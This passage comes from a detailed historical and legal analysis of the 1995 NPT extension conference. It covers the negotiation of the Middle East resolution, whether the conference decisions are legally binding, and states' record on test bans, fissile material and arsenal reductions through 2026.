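The only reason Decision 3 gives for the extension is that a majority supported it. In Dhanapala's draft of 7 May, the conference decided "by consensus" that this majority existed, but he deleted those two words because some governments wanted them removed. Basing the extension on a majority made it easier for opponents to accept. It also protected the extension from later disputes over the promises, because no later failure to disarm could change the fact that the majority existed on 11 May.

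Müller recalled that, late in the negotiations, the draft under consideration listed the three decisions in a single sentence. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, an American lawyer, feared that this would help governments argue that the principles were conditions of the extension. She did not want to start a debate by objecting, so she asked the German ambassador to propose putting the decisions on separate lines, as an editorial change. He did, and nobody objected. Müller believed that nobody else had recorded this episode, so the account rests on his memory alone.

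Because there was no vote, there is no record of how many governments accepted permanence only because of the promises. Iran called the outcome a "conditional indefinite extension". ACRONYM reports that many others drew the same conclusion because the members approved the promises before the extension. The nuclear-weapon states and their allies treat each decision as independent. The text better supports their reading, although Dhanapala and Rydell are surely right that the members would not have accepted permanence without a vote if the promises had been missing.

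The nuclear-weapon states also refused any timetable for eliminating their arsenals, calling it unrealistic. Rauf and Johnson note that some European and Pacific members of the Western group had joined the non-aligned states in asking for one. South Africa did not insist on a timetable, and Minty said that his government had sometimes preferred weak wording to strong wording that nobody would carry out. The only firm deadline for disarmament, 1996, applied to a test ban that diplomats were already negotiating and the United States supported.

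### The security assurances that Washington did not have to give

Non-aligned governments wanted a treaty in which the nuclear-weapon states promised never to use nuclear weapons against members that had none. Instead, each of the five nuclear-weapon states made its own statement on the subject in early April 1995. The United Nations Security Council took note of these statements in Resolution 984 on 11 April, six days before the conference opened.

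Graham's memorandum of November 1994 included legally binding assurances among the possible concessions. The Defense Department did not much like the memorandum but thought he was probably right. When asked in Rotterdam whether Washington would have agreed to such assurances, Graham answered, "I think we could have." His evidence supports Onderco and Nuti's conclusion that Washington had such an offer in reserve, but he stressed that this was his own judgment and did not claim that the president had authorised an offer.

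A joint promise by all five would have been harder to get. The Russian ambassador, Grigory Berdennikov, said that four had agreed on a common formula in Geneva but that China would accept only a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. He thought it would have been foolish for the four to bind themselves and leave China free. Dhanapala and Rydell place more responsibility on Britain and France, which they say opposed legally binding guarantees in a treaty.

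Washington could still have made a binding promise of its own. South Africa favoured binding assurances, but Minty said there was no time to build agreement on them, and the other governments settled for the promise to consider further steps.

### Whether the promises are legally binding

Decision 3 binds every member because Article X.2 allows a majority to decide how long the treaty lasts. Opinions differ on whether Decisions 1 and 2 are legally binding. Rauf and Johnson write that the conference adopted all three under Article X.2 and so made them binding, but elsewhere in the same article they describe Decisions 1 and 2 as only politically binding. The second view fits the texts better, because Article X.2 covers only duration. Decision 1 has some basis in Article VIII.3, which provides for review conferences, but Decision 2 invokes no power to create new duties.

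Dhanapala also called Decisions 1 and 2 "politically binding". He saw them as the political foundation of the extension, not as promises governments could ignore. Nabil Fahmy, who had advised Egypt's foreign minister, said his government clearly understood at the time that they were not legally binding. Rauf and Johnson suggest that political commitments can acquire legal force through customary law. But that would require states to act consistently in the belief that the law demanded it, which a single conference cannot establish.

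A better legal argument for Decision 2 is that it helps show what Article VI already requires. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of later agreements between the parties about its meaning. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works to codify international law, concluded in 2018 that a conference decision, even one adopted by consensus, can be such an agreement if the parties actually agreed on the interpretation.

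Decision 2 calls its three disarmament goals "important in the full realization and effective implementation of article VI". A nuclear-weapon state that made no effort to pursue them would therefore find it harder to claim good faith. But "important" does not mean "compulsory", and the drafters chose words that governments with opposing views could accept.

Russia disputes part of this reading. Berdennikov argued that the treaty treats nuclear disarmament only as part of general and complete disarmament, meaning the abolition of nearly all national armed forces and weapons. He said the reviews after 1995 wrongly separated the two. The wording of Decision 2 counts against his argument, because it assigns the reduction of nuclear weapons to the nuclear-weapon states and general and complete disarmament to all states.

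In July 1996 the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, gave an advisory opinion on the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges held unanimously that states must pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. This went further than the wording of Article VI, which mentions only the pursuit of negotiations. The court noted that the 1995 conference had reaffirmed the importance of Article VI, but it did not rule on the status of Decision 2. The opinion also refers to the national security assurances, but its conclusions do not include a ruling that they are legally binding, contrary to what Graham recalled in Rotterdam.

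Advisory opinions do not bind states. American officials have since argued that Article VI requires an honest effort to negotiate but no particular result, and that the court went beyond the question it was asked. In December 1996 the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against a General Assembly resolution that sought to follow up the opinion with negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. China voted for it. The Marshall Islands sued Britain over Article VI in 2014, but the court dismissed the case two years later without deciding what the article requires.

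### What each promise required

Decisions 1 and 2 give no member the right to reopen the extension if another fails to keep its promises. A disappointed government can complain at the next review or leave the treaty under Article X.1, but it could already do both before 1995. Only the safeguards promise has a procedure for handling non-compliance. Members that suspect a violation are to take their evidence to the IAEA, which can investigate and decide what to do. That procedure applies mainly to the non-nuclear-weapon states.

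In the table, "none" means that the text provides for no consequence beyond discussion at a review.

| Decision | Promise | Who owed it | By when | How to judge delivery | Consequence of default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regular review conferences | All members | 2000, then every five years | Whether they meet | None |
| 1 | Preparatory meetings on substance as well as procedure | All members | Each of the three years before a conference, from 1997 | Whether they meet and make recommendations | None |
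| 1 | Reviews that evaluate the past and identify further steps | All members | Every conference | Whether the conference does both | None |
| 2 | Universal membership | States outside the treaty, with efforts by all members | "Earliest date" | Number of states still outside | None |
| 2 | Good-faith negotiations on disarmament | Nuclear-weapon states | No date | No agreed test | None |
| 2 | Completed negotiations on a test ban | Conference on Disarmament | 1996 | A finished treaty text | None |
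| 2 | "Utmost restraint" before the test ban enters into force | Nuclear-weapon states | Immediately | Number of tests, but no stated limit | None |
| 2 | Negotiations to end production of fissile material for weapons | No state named; mandate from the Conference on Disarmament | Immediate start, early conclusion | Whether talks begin and produce a treaty | None |
| 2 | Efforts to reduce and finally eliminate nuclear weapons | Nuclear-weapon states | No date | Size of arsenals, but no baseline or target | None |
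| 2 | General and complete disarmament | All states | No date | No agreed test | None |
| 2 | More zones free of nuclear weapons | States in each region, with support from nuclear-weapon states | Additional zones "welcome" by 2000 | Number of zones and support for their protocols | None |
| 2 | Consideration of further security assurances | No state named | No date | Whether governments discuss further steps | None |
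| 2 | Safeguards agreements in force and observed | Mainly non-nuclear-weapon states | "Without delay" for missing agreements | IAEA records and inspections | IAEA can investigate and act on violations |
| 2 | Full safeguards as a condition of new nuclear supplies | Exporting states | Each new supply arrangement | Terms of the arrangement | None |
| 2 | Safeguards on material moved from military to peaceful use | Nuclear-weapon states | "As soon as practicable" | IAEA records | None |
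| 2 | Help with peaceful nuclear energy and adequate resources for the IAEA | All members | No date | Trade, aid and budget figures, but no target | None |
| 2 | High standards of nuclear safety and more open export controls | All states for safety; interested members for exports | No date | National practice | None |

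## Securing Arab consent with the Middle East resolution

Decision 2 already offered the Arab states language that made universal membership of the treaty an urgent priority and encouraged nuclear-weapon-free zones in tense regions "such as in the Middle East". Egypt also wanted a separate text on the region. It could not stop the indefinite extension, but it could prevent members from adopting the extension without a vote, and it used that leverage to get the Middle East resolution.

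### What Egypt wanted

Egypt signed the NPT in the late 1960s but said it would ratify only if Israel joined. It ratified in 1981 although Israel had not joined. In *Oral History Interview with Nabil Fahmy* (Elbahtimy, 2017), Fahmy said that Egypt had ratified on the understanding that the United States would bring Israel into the treaty. He was more cautious at the Rotterdam meeting, where he said that the major powers had promised only their best efforts and that nobody had put this in writing.

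After ratifying the treaty, Egypt had little left to trade for Israeli membership. Fahmy recalled a conversation in New York, shortly before or after the 1995 conference, in which Richard Perle, a former Pentagon official, asked why Israel should join when Egypt already had. For Egypt, an indefinite extension threatened to make this imbalance permanent.

Egypt had tried two other routes. One was a working group on arms control and regional security, set up at Egypt's request within the peace process that began at Madrid in 1991. Fahmy said that Israel refused to negotiate about nuclear weapons there and that the group held only one rather academic session on verification. Robert Einhorn, the group's American co-chairman, who later negotiated the Middle East resolution, told Onderco (2017), in *Oral History Interview with Robert Einhorn*, that the group had made good progress on confidence-building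 measures but collapsed over the nuclear question.

Einhorn suspected that Egypt was also worried about its standing. Israeli officials were getting on well with delegations from North Africa and the Gulf, and pressing the nuclear issue put Egypt back in charge of the Arab side. But he did not think this was the whole explanation, because Egypt had pursued Israeli nuclear disarmament for decades.

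Egypt also negotiated privately with Shimon Peres, then Israel's foreign minister. According to Fahmy, Peres's team accepted a formula that committed Israel to the NPT reasonably soon after a regional peace, but the understanding collapsed within a week because Peres could not win support for it in Israel.

The United States sought a step from Israel short of joining the treaty. In the spring of 1994 Egypt's foreign minister, Amr Moussa, told Thomas Graham that Egypt would oppose indefinite extension unless Israel took at least a step towards membership. Graham made seven trips to Egypt, and Secretary of State Warren Christopher made two to the region for this purpose. Israeli foreign ministry officials told Graham they would consider a small step, but Israel did not take one.

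Egyptian President Hosni Mubarak had publicly opposed indefinite extension, and his delegation went to New York with instructions to vote against it, but not to leave the treaty or obstruct the rest of the conference. Some of the Egyptians thought they could block even a 25-year extension. Fahmy considered this far-fetched and assumed that the supporters of indefinite extension had the votes. The delegation therefore planned from the start to seek a resolution on the Middle East.

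### How a losing vote became valuable

If the conference had voted on everything, Egypt would have had little to bargain with. Fahmy expected both the extension and an Egyptian resolution on the Middle East to win majorities. Egypt would then have been bound by a permanent treaty it had voted against. It would have gained a resolution, probably without American support, much like the one it already obtained every year in the United Nations General Assembly.

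Egypt gained leverage once Dhanapala and the main supporters of the extension wanted to avoid a vote. A decision could pass without a vote only if no member asked for one, so Egypt could block that outcome by asking, even though it would lose the vote. A vote would also have forced other Arab governments to take sides in public. Fahmy said that several of them could not have voted for the extension, although none would have taken the lead in demanding a vote.

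Madeleine Albright, then the American ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that the members adopt the extension without a vote but vote on the Middle East resolution. The United States would abstain or vote against the resolution; Fahmy was not sure which she had said. He replied that the conference must treat both texts the same way. If it voted on the resolution, it would also have to vote on the extension, and Egypt would vote against the extension.

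Egypt's threat to call a vote was fairly credible because it already had instructions to vote no. The threat also forced the Americans to help write the resolution, since they could hardly let a text they found unacceptable pass without a vote. But Egypt had reason to compromise too, because calling a vote would have ended the chance of a resolution with American backing and angered a government that gave it a great deal of aid.

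The United States had at first been content to win a vote. Fahmy said that Egypt had more room to negotiate once it sensed that the Americans had changed their minds.

Fahmy also claimed some credit for the wording of Decision 3. When Dhanapala asked him for a compromise, he answered that Egypt could accept an accurate sentence but not an exaggerated one. Egypt could let the conference record that a majority supported indefinite extension, and then state that it was not part of that majority. Fahmy remembered the phrase as "widespread majority", which is not in the text, and other governments had also objected to the word "consensus", so his part in the drafting may have been smaller than he remembered.

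### From the Arab draft to the depositaries' draft

Egypt's first version dealt only with nuclear weapons and named Israel. Fahmy described it as factual, without the condemnations usual in United Nations texts on the subject. Like Israel, Djibouti, Oman and the United Arab Emirates had not joined the treaty, and an early version named them too. They objected to being grouped with Israel. Fahmy thought they were right and blamed the drafting.

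According to Rauf and Johnson, the Arab resolution became a serious problem late on 9 May, two days before the extension decision. Fahmy recalled that Egypt put its resolution forward very early in the conference, but he may have been thinking of informal drafts. *The 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference* lists the 14 sponsors of the formal version: Algeria, Bahrain, Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Libya, Mauritania, Morocco, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Sudan, Tunisia and Yemen. Syria took part in the negotiations but was not a sponsor.

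The United States refused to single out Israel. According to Rauf and Johnson, it argued that doing so could damage the peace process and, with it, the prospects for a Middle East zone. Einhorn also rejected Arab proposals that all states in the region join the NPT or accept safeguards as a first step towards the zone. He argued that a state with nuclear weapons would have to give them up to do either, so these steps belonged at the end of the process.

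Israel influenced the text from outside the negotiations. Einhorn briefed Israeli officials almost every day, and Graham remembered him going to the telephone about every half-hour during the last night's talks. The Israelis would have preferred no resolution, but accepted one because they knew how much an extension without a vote mattered to Washington. As far as Fahmy could remember, the Egyptians never spoke to the Israelis during the conference. This was deliberate, because Egypt wanted to negotiate with the treaty's members.

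#### The approaches to Cairo

The Americans also tried to bypass the Egyptian delegation. Fahmy told the Rotterdam meeting that Vice President Al Gore telephoned Mubarak, who did not take the call. Gore then spoke to Mubarak's adviser Osama el-Baz, who called the head of the delegation, Nabil Elaraby, during the negotiations. Elaraby would not come to the phone. Minutes later Albright told Elaraby what his new instructions were, but he had not received any. President Clinton then wrote to Mubarak to complain about the delegation, and Mubarak told it to carry on.

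In Einhorn's version, Clinton telephoned Mubarak, who was puzzled and had apparently not been following the issue. Einhorn believed that Mubarak then sent the Egyptian delegation new instructions. Einhorn remembered Albright almost pinning Elaraby against a wall near a lift and telling him that his instructions had changed. Einhorn said that he and Fahmy then settled the remaining language.

Rauf and Johnson confirm only that Clinton became involved while he was in Moscow. Graham said he played no part in these contacts and could not explain the confusion. Fahmy and Einhorn agree on what Albright claimed but not on whether it was true. Fahmy has the better evidence about what Mubarak knew. He had written a memorandum of about 15 pages on the coming disarmament negotiations, and he said that Mubarak had approved every proposed action in it. In 1990, Mubarak had also himself proposed a zone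 free of all weapons of mass destruction. He may still have been puzzled by the particular dispute that Clinton raised.

#### Who would sponsor the resolution

Fahmy and Graham both placed the decisive talks in the basement of the United Nations, but their accounts differ. According to Graham, the negotiators had no agreed text on the night before the extension. They were arguing about whether to name Israel when representatives of Djibouti, Oman and the United Arab Emirates arrived and asked not to be named. Egypt and Syria then refused to sponsor a resolution that did not name Israel. Dhanapala would not sponsor it either, and suggested to Graham that the depositary states do so. Graham agreed for the United States and telephoned the British and Russians.

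In Fahmy's account, Egypt suggested that the treaty's depositaries sponsor the resolution. Albright asked how she could support a resolution that named Israel, and he replied that any Egyptian resolution would have to name it. If she wanted different language, the United States and the other depositaries could submit the text. Egyptian diplomats could not easily defend their own resolution at home if it omitted Israel's name, but they could accept such a text from the depositaries, and it would carry more weight.

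Both men may be right, since Fahmy could have made the suggestion to Albright before Dhanapala repeated it to Graham. Einhorn did not know whether Graham had received the request from the Egyptians or from Dhanapala. He said a colleague told him about Graham's decision afterwards, but Graham insisted that Einhorn had been at the meeting. Einhorn would have preferred joint American and Egyptian sponsorship. He expected Egypt to argue later that the depositaries were responsible for the resolution and had to make it work.

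Britain and Russia sponsored a text they had not negotiated. Michael Weston said he agreed to it for Britain without reading it or consulting London, because he feared losing the indefinite extension at the last moment. Grigory Berdennikov thought the Russians had read it but had probably not referred it to Moscow.

The depositaries' draft covered chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones. Fahmy said the Americans had asked for this and that Egypt agreed because it matched Mubarak's 1990 proposal, although he wondered how the members of a nuclear treaty could monitor chemical weapons. Onderco and Nuti give another reason in their summary of the Rotterdam meeting: some Arab states with nuclear facilities outside safeguards did not want a text that labelled them. The wider scope also meant that the resolution was no longer only about Israel's weapons, and that Arab governments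 that had refused to join the Chemical Weapons Convention had something to give up too.

The Americans also argued that a zone was impossible in the near future and proposed calling for practical steps towards one. Fahmy considered this reasonable, though not ambitious.

#### Iran's objection

The depositaries submitted their draft on 10 May. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) shows that delegations received the English text only on the morning of 11 May and the translations during the meeting. Dhanapala had to ask the members to waive a rule requiring 24 hours' notice.

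The meeting was due to begin at ten o'clock but opened at 12.10. Iran opposed the Middle East peace process and had objected to the draft's endorsement of it. Graham recalled delegates standing around the Iranian ambassador's seat for perhaps two hours until they found words he could accept. Dhanapala then read out an amended first paragraph, which still endorsed the aims of the peace process but recognised that these efforts, "as well as other efforts", contributed to a Middle East zone. That phrase was probably the concession, because it allowed for progress outside the peace process. Iran still recorded its reservations after the adoption.

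According to the verbatim record, Dhanapala asked once for objections to all three decisions together, and the members adopted them before he turned to the Middle East resolution. The treaty was therefore already permanent when the members approved the resolution that Egypt had demanded, and Egypt had to trust that nobody would object to it. Graham instead remembered Dhanapala asking for objections to each text in turn, and Rauf and Johnson also describe separate adoptions of the three decisions.

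### What the resolution says

The preamble to the Middle East resolution recalls earlier United Nations and IAEA texts, including the Security Council resolution that required Iraq to disarm after the 1991 Gulf War. It also mentions the other decisions of 11 May, but the extension decision does not mention the Middle East resolution or the region.

| Paragraph | What it provides | Who must act | By when |
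|---|---|---|---|
| 1, as amended | Endorses the aims of the peace process and recognises that this and other efforts contribute to a zone | Nobody | No date |
| 2 | Welcomes a committee's call for the remaining non-members to join the treaty | States outside the treaty | No date |
| 3 | Notes with concern that the region has nuclear facilities without safeguards, and urges non-members operating such facilities to accept full safeguards | In the region, Israel | No date |
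| 4 | Calls on all Middle Eastern states still outside the treaty, "without exception", to join and accept full safeguards | Israel and the Arab non-members | "As soon as possible" |
| 5 | Calls for practical steps "in appropriate forums" towards a verifiable zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their delivery systems, and for restraint from anything that would prevent it | All states in the Middle East | No date |
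| 6 | Calls for cooperation and "utmost efforts" to ensure that "regional parties" establish the zone early | All treaty members, especially the nuclear-weapon states | "Early" |

The resolution does not name Israel but describes its position clearly enough to identify it. After the adoption, Elaraby said the resolution was addressed primarily to Israel, as the only state in the region with nuclear facilities outside IAEA safeguards. Paragraph 4 is a compromise on the Arab demands that Einhorn had resisted. It calls for treaty membership and safeguards but does not make them the first steps towards the zone.

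Paragraph 5 gives few details of what governments would do. It does not list the states of the Middle East, name a forum or give an example of a practical step. It calls for a zone that members can verify but does not specify who would inspect it. Israel wanted the states of the region to have their own verification arrangements, and Einhorn thought the Egyptians were less enthusiastic.

Only paragraph 6 calls on the treaty's members as a group to do anything. A member could try to show that the United States or Russia had not made its "utmost efforts", but the text contains no measure of effort. The paragraph also leaves the creation of the zone to the states of the region. This reflects an American and Israeli principle that outsiders must not impose one, and it gives every outside power an explanation if no zone is created.

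The resolution gives nobody the task of judging progress. It does not provide for a conference, a coordinator or a report, gives the IAEA no new role, and sets no consequence for failure. Arab states could raise the subject at reviews, but they could have done that without a resolution. Graham later called the text binding on all members, although its legal basis is no firmer than that of Decision 2.

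Israel, the state whose consent mattered most, was not a party to the treaty. The conference's official record lists it among ten observer states, along with Djibouti, Oman and the United Arab Emirates. It could not vote on the resolution or block it, and was not bound by it. As Einhorn understood it, Israel would consider the zone and the NPT only after it had peace with every country in the region and concerns about weapons programmes in states such as Iran and Iraq had ended. The resolution did not change those conditions or offer Israel anything for relaxing them.

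The agreement therefore depended on what the United States was willing and able to do with Israel. Fahmy said the Americans told the Egyptians "every other day" that they would get Israel on board, but that the Egyptians did not take this seriously. Weston suggested that the Americans must have promised only to try, and Graham recalled a promise to do the best they could. None of them described a written commitment or a specific action that Washington had agreed to take.

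Fahmy acknowledged that Egypt had received no legal promise, but he expected the depositaries to feel some obligation after sponsoring the resolution. Einhorn had no specific next step in mind and told Onderco, "We had dodged a bullet." According to Onderco, officials from other countries had expected enough progress for Israel to join the treaty within five, ten or perhaps fifteen years.

### Whether the extension depended on the resolution

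There is much better evidence that the members needed the Middle East resolution to adopt the indefinite extension without a vote than that they needed it to adopt the extension at all. Accounts of 1995 differ on which claim they make.

Canada's draft resolution for indefinite extension had the 90 signatures it needed on 4 May, five days before the Arab resolution threatened the agreement. The conference's lists of sponsors show that none of the 14 Arab states signed Canada's draft. It eventually had 111 sponsors, 21 more than the majority required, so it could have passed even if every Arab state had voted against it.

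Fahmy and Einhorn disagree about much else, but both thought the extension would have passed without the Middle East resolution. Onderco and Nuti reach the same conclusion. Einhorn went too far in saying that the majority was secure before the delegations reached New York, since Canada was still collecting signatures in May, but it was secure by the time negotiators were writing the resolution.

The broader claim was more plausible before the conference. In February 1995 the Washington Institute's *Extending the Nuclear Non-proliferation Treaty* called the Middle East debate one of the key factors in whether the treaty would be extended at all. But by the eve of the conference, the institute's *President Mubarak's Visit and Middle East Nuclear Debate* credited American diplomacy with considerable success in calming that debate.

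Weston's fear of losing everything at the last moment shows that supporters of indefinite extension were still nervous in May. Malaysia and Nigeria said on 11 May that a secret or free vote would have gone differently. But their complaints were mainly about disarmament, and there is no evidence that enough sponsors of Canada's proposal would have withdrawn their support over the Middle East.

One determined government could have forced a vote. Einhorn called the resolution essential to avoiding one, and Kimball and Rydell agree. Rauf and Johnson describe it as the minimum the Arab states required to acquiesce. It is uncertain whether Egypt would have carried out its threat. Malaysia wanted a secret ballot and still let the decisions pass, and Egypt would have had to defy the United States before the whole conference. But Egypt's delegation had instructions to vote no, and the Americans took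 the threat seriously enough to rewrite the resolution and sponsor it.

According to UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, the Arab states' position is that they agreed to the indefinite extension because of the resolution. Their statements on 11 May were less uniform. Algeria welcomed the permanent treaty and called the resolution a fourth pillar of the conference's results. Jordan still preferred a rolling extension but deferred to the majority. Elaraby called the resolution a step in the right direction but said Egypt could not support an indefinite extension while Israel remained outside the treaty. Syria rejected both the extension and the resolution but did not ask for a vote on either.

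## Carrying out the disarmament and review promises, 1995 to 2026

### The test ban

China exploded a nuclear device on 15 May 1995, four days after the conference adopted Decision 2, which asked the nuclear-weapon states for "utmost restraint" in testing. China carried out three more tests before it stopped in July 1996. France, which had paused testing in 1992, exploded six devices in the Pacific between September 1995 and January 1996. Decision 2 set no limit on the number of tests, but ten in under fifteen months are hard to reconcile with any ordinary meaning of "utmost restraint".

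Governments completed the test ban treaty by the 1996 deadline, but without the approval of the Conference on Disarmament, the body named in Decision 2. India used the Conference's consensus rule to block the text in August 1996, objecting that the nuclear-weapon states had set no date for disarming and that the treaty could not take effect without India's own ratification. Australia then took the text to the United Nations General Assembly, which needed only a majority and adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3.

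The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states that had nuclear reactors in the 1990s ratify it. Decision 2 did not require entry into force. By 2025, 187 states had signed the treaty and 178 had ratified it, but nine of the 44 required ratifications were still missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023.

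The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has no more of the 44 ratifications it needs to enter into force than it had in 2010. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the 2010 review, which recorded 35 of them and welcomed statements by Indonesia and the United States that they intended to ratify. Indonesia ratified in 2012, but the United States has not, and Russia later revoked its ratification, which returned the total to 35.

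The nuclear-weapon states have a better record on testing itself. None of the five has acknowledged a nuclear explosion since July 1996. Outside that group, India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. Flatoff and Kimball report that the United States accused China at the 2026 review conference of conducting a prohibited test in 2020. China denies it. The alleged explosion was very small, and tests of that size are difficult to detect from outside.

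President Donald Trump has threatened to resume American nuclear testing (Kimball, *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, 2026). *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026) mentions reports that the United States might also stop funding the organisation in Vienna that monitors the test ban.

### Fissile material

Negotiations to end the production of fissile material for weapons were supposed to begin immediately, but as of 2026 they have not begun. The Conference on Disarmament had agreed on a mandate for them in March 1995, before the NPT members met in New York.

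The Conference on Disarmament requires consensus on procedure as well as on treaties. Its 65 members must agree on a programme of work every year, and an unfinished programme lapses when the year ends. Any member can therefore block talks on one subject because it wants talks on another or expects to dislike the result. Blocking the talks also spares it from having to defend its position in them.

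Several governments have used this power. In the first years, some non-aligned members refused to start negotiations on fissile material without parallel talks on nuclear disarmament. A committee met for a few weeks in 1998, but the members did not renew it. China then wanted negotiations on weapons in outer space, which the United States refused. In 2004 the United States said that a fissile material treaty could not be verified effectively.

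In May 2009 the members agreed on a programme that included the negotiations, but Pakistan then blocked the decisions needed to carry it out. It argued that a ban on future production would leave India with a permanent advantage in existing stocks. In 1995 the NPT's members had left open whether the ban would cover existing stocks, and this question has become one of the main reasons for the deadlock.

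As a non-member, Pakistan owed the NPT's members nothing under Decision 2. This gives the nuclear-weapon states a fair excuse for the years since 2009, but a weaker one for the previous fourteen. They could also have negotiated among themselves in another forum. Instead, the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and France have declared that they no longer produce fissile material for weapons, while China has not. Each of the four can reverse its declaration on its own. Rauf reports that the United States plans to produce highly enriched uranium again by 2030 and that China restarted plutonium separation in 2026, though both materials also have non-weapons uses.

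### The size of the arsenals

Decision 2 called for "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons, and for a long time the United States and Russia reduced theirs. Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen estimated that the world had roughly 40,000 warheads in 1995, many of them Russian ones waiting to be dismantled. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that 12,187 remained in January 2026, about 70 per cent fewer. The American military stockpile, which excludes retired warheads, fell from 10,904 to about 3,700.

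START I, a 1991 treaty, required the United States and Russia to reduce their deployed strategic warheads (those on missiles or at bomber bases, ready for use) to 6,000 each by the end of 2001. In 1995 both were still above that limit, so together they had more than 12,000. The Federation of American Scientists' *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (2026) gives 1,670 for the United States and 1,796 for Russia. The treaty and the estimate count warheads differently, but the drop is too large for any choice of counting rules to eliminate.

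The reductions have almost stopped. The world total fell by only 54 warheads during 2025, according to Kristensen and Korda's estimates, published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026). The number of retired warheads fell by 185, but the number in the stockpiles available for use rose by 131. Russia accounts for 91 of those 131, and part of its increase comes from a revised estimate, so a single year's figures are weak evidence of a new build-up. However, Kristensen and Korda expect that new warheads may soon enter the stockpiles faster than the United States and Russia dismantle old ones.

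China is the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states with more warheads than in 1995. It had an estimated 620 in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, a commentary from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, puts the growth at roughly a hundred a year since 2023. That fits the earlier estimates but not the latest increase of about 20.

China's missile force is expanding faster than one would expect from the number of warheads. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, and American officials believe it has loaded over 100 missiles into new silos. Most of its warheads are apparently still in storage, with at most 34 deployed. Britain also changed direction in 2021, raising its ceiling from 225 warheads to 260, although its arsenal has probably not grown yet.

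For the first time since 1972, no treaty limits American or Russian nuclear arsenals. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the limits for another year. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* (2026) reports that the United States did not reciprocate, and that American officials described the expiry as the end of unilateral American restraint. Researchers have also lost the official figures that the treaty required both countries to exchange.

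### Security assurances and the other goals

The separate national statements of April 1995 are still the only assurances against nuclear attack that extend to nearly every non-nuclear-weapon state. Each government can change its own statement, as the United States did in 2010 when it removed a Cold War exception and limited the promise to states that comply with their NPT obligations. China still has the broadest policy, a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first.

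Legally binding assurances exist only for certain regions. Treaties that create nuclear-weapon-free zones have protocols in which the nuclear-weapon states promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against countries in the zones. All five have ratified the protocol for Latin America and the Caribbean. All but the United States have ratified those for Africa, the South Pacific and Central Asia, which the United States has only signed. As of 2025, none of the five had signed the protocol for South-East Asia. Several governments also attached conditions that weaken their promises.

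Decision 2 required only that members consider further steps, and they have considered them many times. By that standard they kept the promise.

Members made more progress on creating nuclear-weapon-free zones. South-East Asian governments signed their treaty in December 1995 and African governments signed theirs in 1996, both before the target year of 2000. Central Asian governments followed in 2006. Membership of the NPT also grew, from 178 states to 191 by the United Nations' count. But North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and India, Pakistan and Israel remain outside the treaty.

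The 2010 review counted 166 states with the required safeguards agreements in force, but the IAEA has found several members, including Iran, in breach of theirs. Exporting governments broke their own promise in 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the rule requiring full safeguards. The NPT's members, including the governments that had exempted India, recalled the rule in the 2010 review document without mentioning the exemption.

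### The thirteen steps and a change of government

In 2000 the first conference under the new review rules agreed on a full final document. It contained thirteen "practical steps" on disarmament, several of which made the goals of Decision 2 more specific. Members were to complete a fissile material treaty within five years and report regularly on how they were carrying out Article VI. The United States and Russia were to bring START II into force and preserve the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences. The five nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals.

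Eight months later George W. Bush became president. His administration opposed the test ban, which the Senate had rejected in 1999, and in December 2001 it gave notice that the United States was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The withdrawal took effect the following June, and Russia declared the next day that START II no longer bound it. Within three years of the 2000 conference, American officials were telling other NPT members that their government no longer supported all thirteen steps.

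The United States had to give six months' notice and state its reasons to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but it could abandon the thirteen steps without any procedure because they were a political commitment by the previous administration. Bush rejected his predecessor's promises to the NPT's members but continued to reduce the arsenal in ways that suited his own policy. In 2002 he and Vladimir Putin signed a treaty that required large cuts in deployed warheads.

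The 2005 conference opened on 2 May and took until 11 May to adopt an agenda, largely because the American delegation did not want it to refer to the 2000 commitments. Egypt insisted on them, and Iran resisted criticism of its nuclear programme. The delegates spent much of the remaining time on procedure, and the conference ended without an agreed text on any subject.

Another change of government revived the process. Barack Obama supported the test ban and the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2016) linked this change in American policy to the success of the 2010 conference, where members agreed on a plan of 64 actions. CNDP India's *NPT Analysis of Outcome* (2017) calls the timetable mild, since the dates mostly concerned reporting. The five nuclear-weapon states did report in 2014, but the plan set no date for cutting arsenals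 or completing any treaty.

In 2010, the members agreed only on the plan for the future. The president alone was responsible for the part of the document that reviewed the previous five years. Decision 1 asks conferences to look both back and forward, so the 2000 conference is the only one since 1995 to have agreed on both.

Obama never got the Senate to vote on the test ban treaty. Trump's first administration said in its 2018 review of nuclear policy that it would not seek ratification. Joe Biden's administration reversed this in its 2022 review and promised to work for the treaty's entry into force. By the 2026 conference Trump was back in office, and his representatives were trying to remove support for the treaty from the final document. The American position on the treaty had changed with every change of party in the White House since 2000. Russia reversed its position under the same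 president, Vladimir Putin, who signed its ratification of the treaty in 2000 and the revocation of that ratification in 2023.

### Reviews without results

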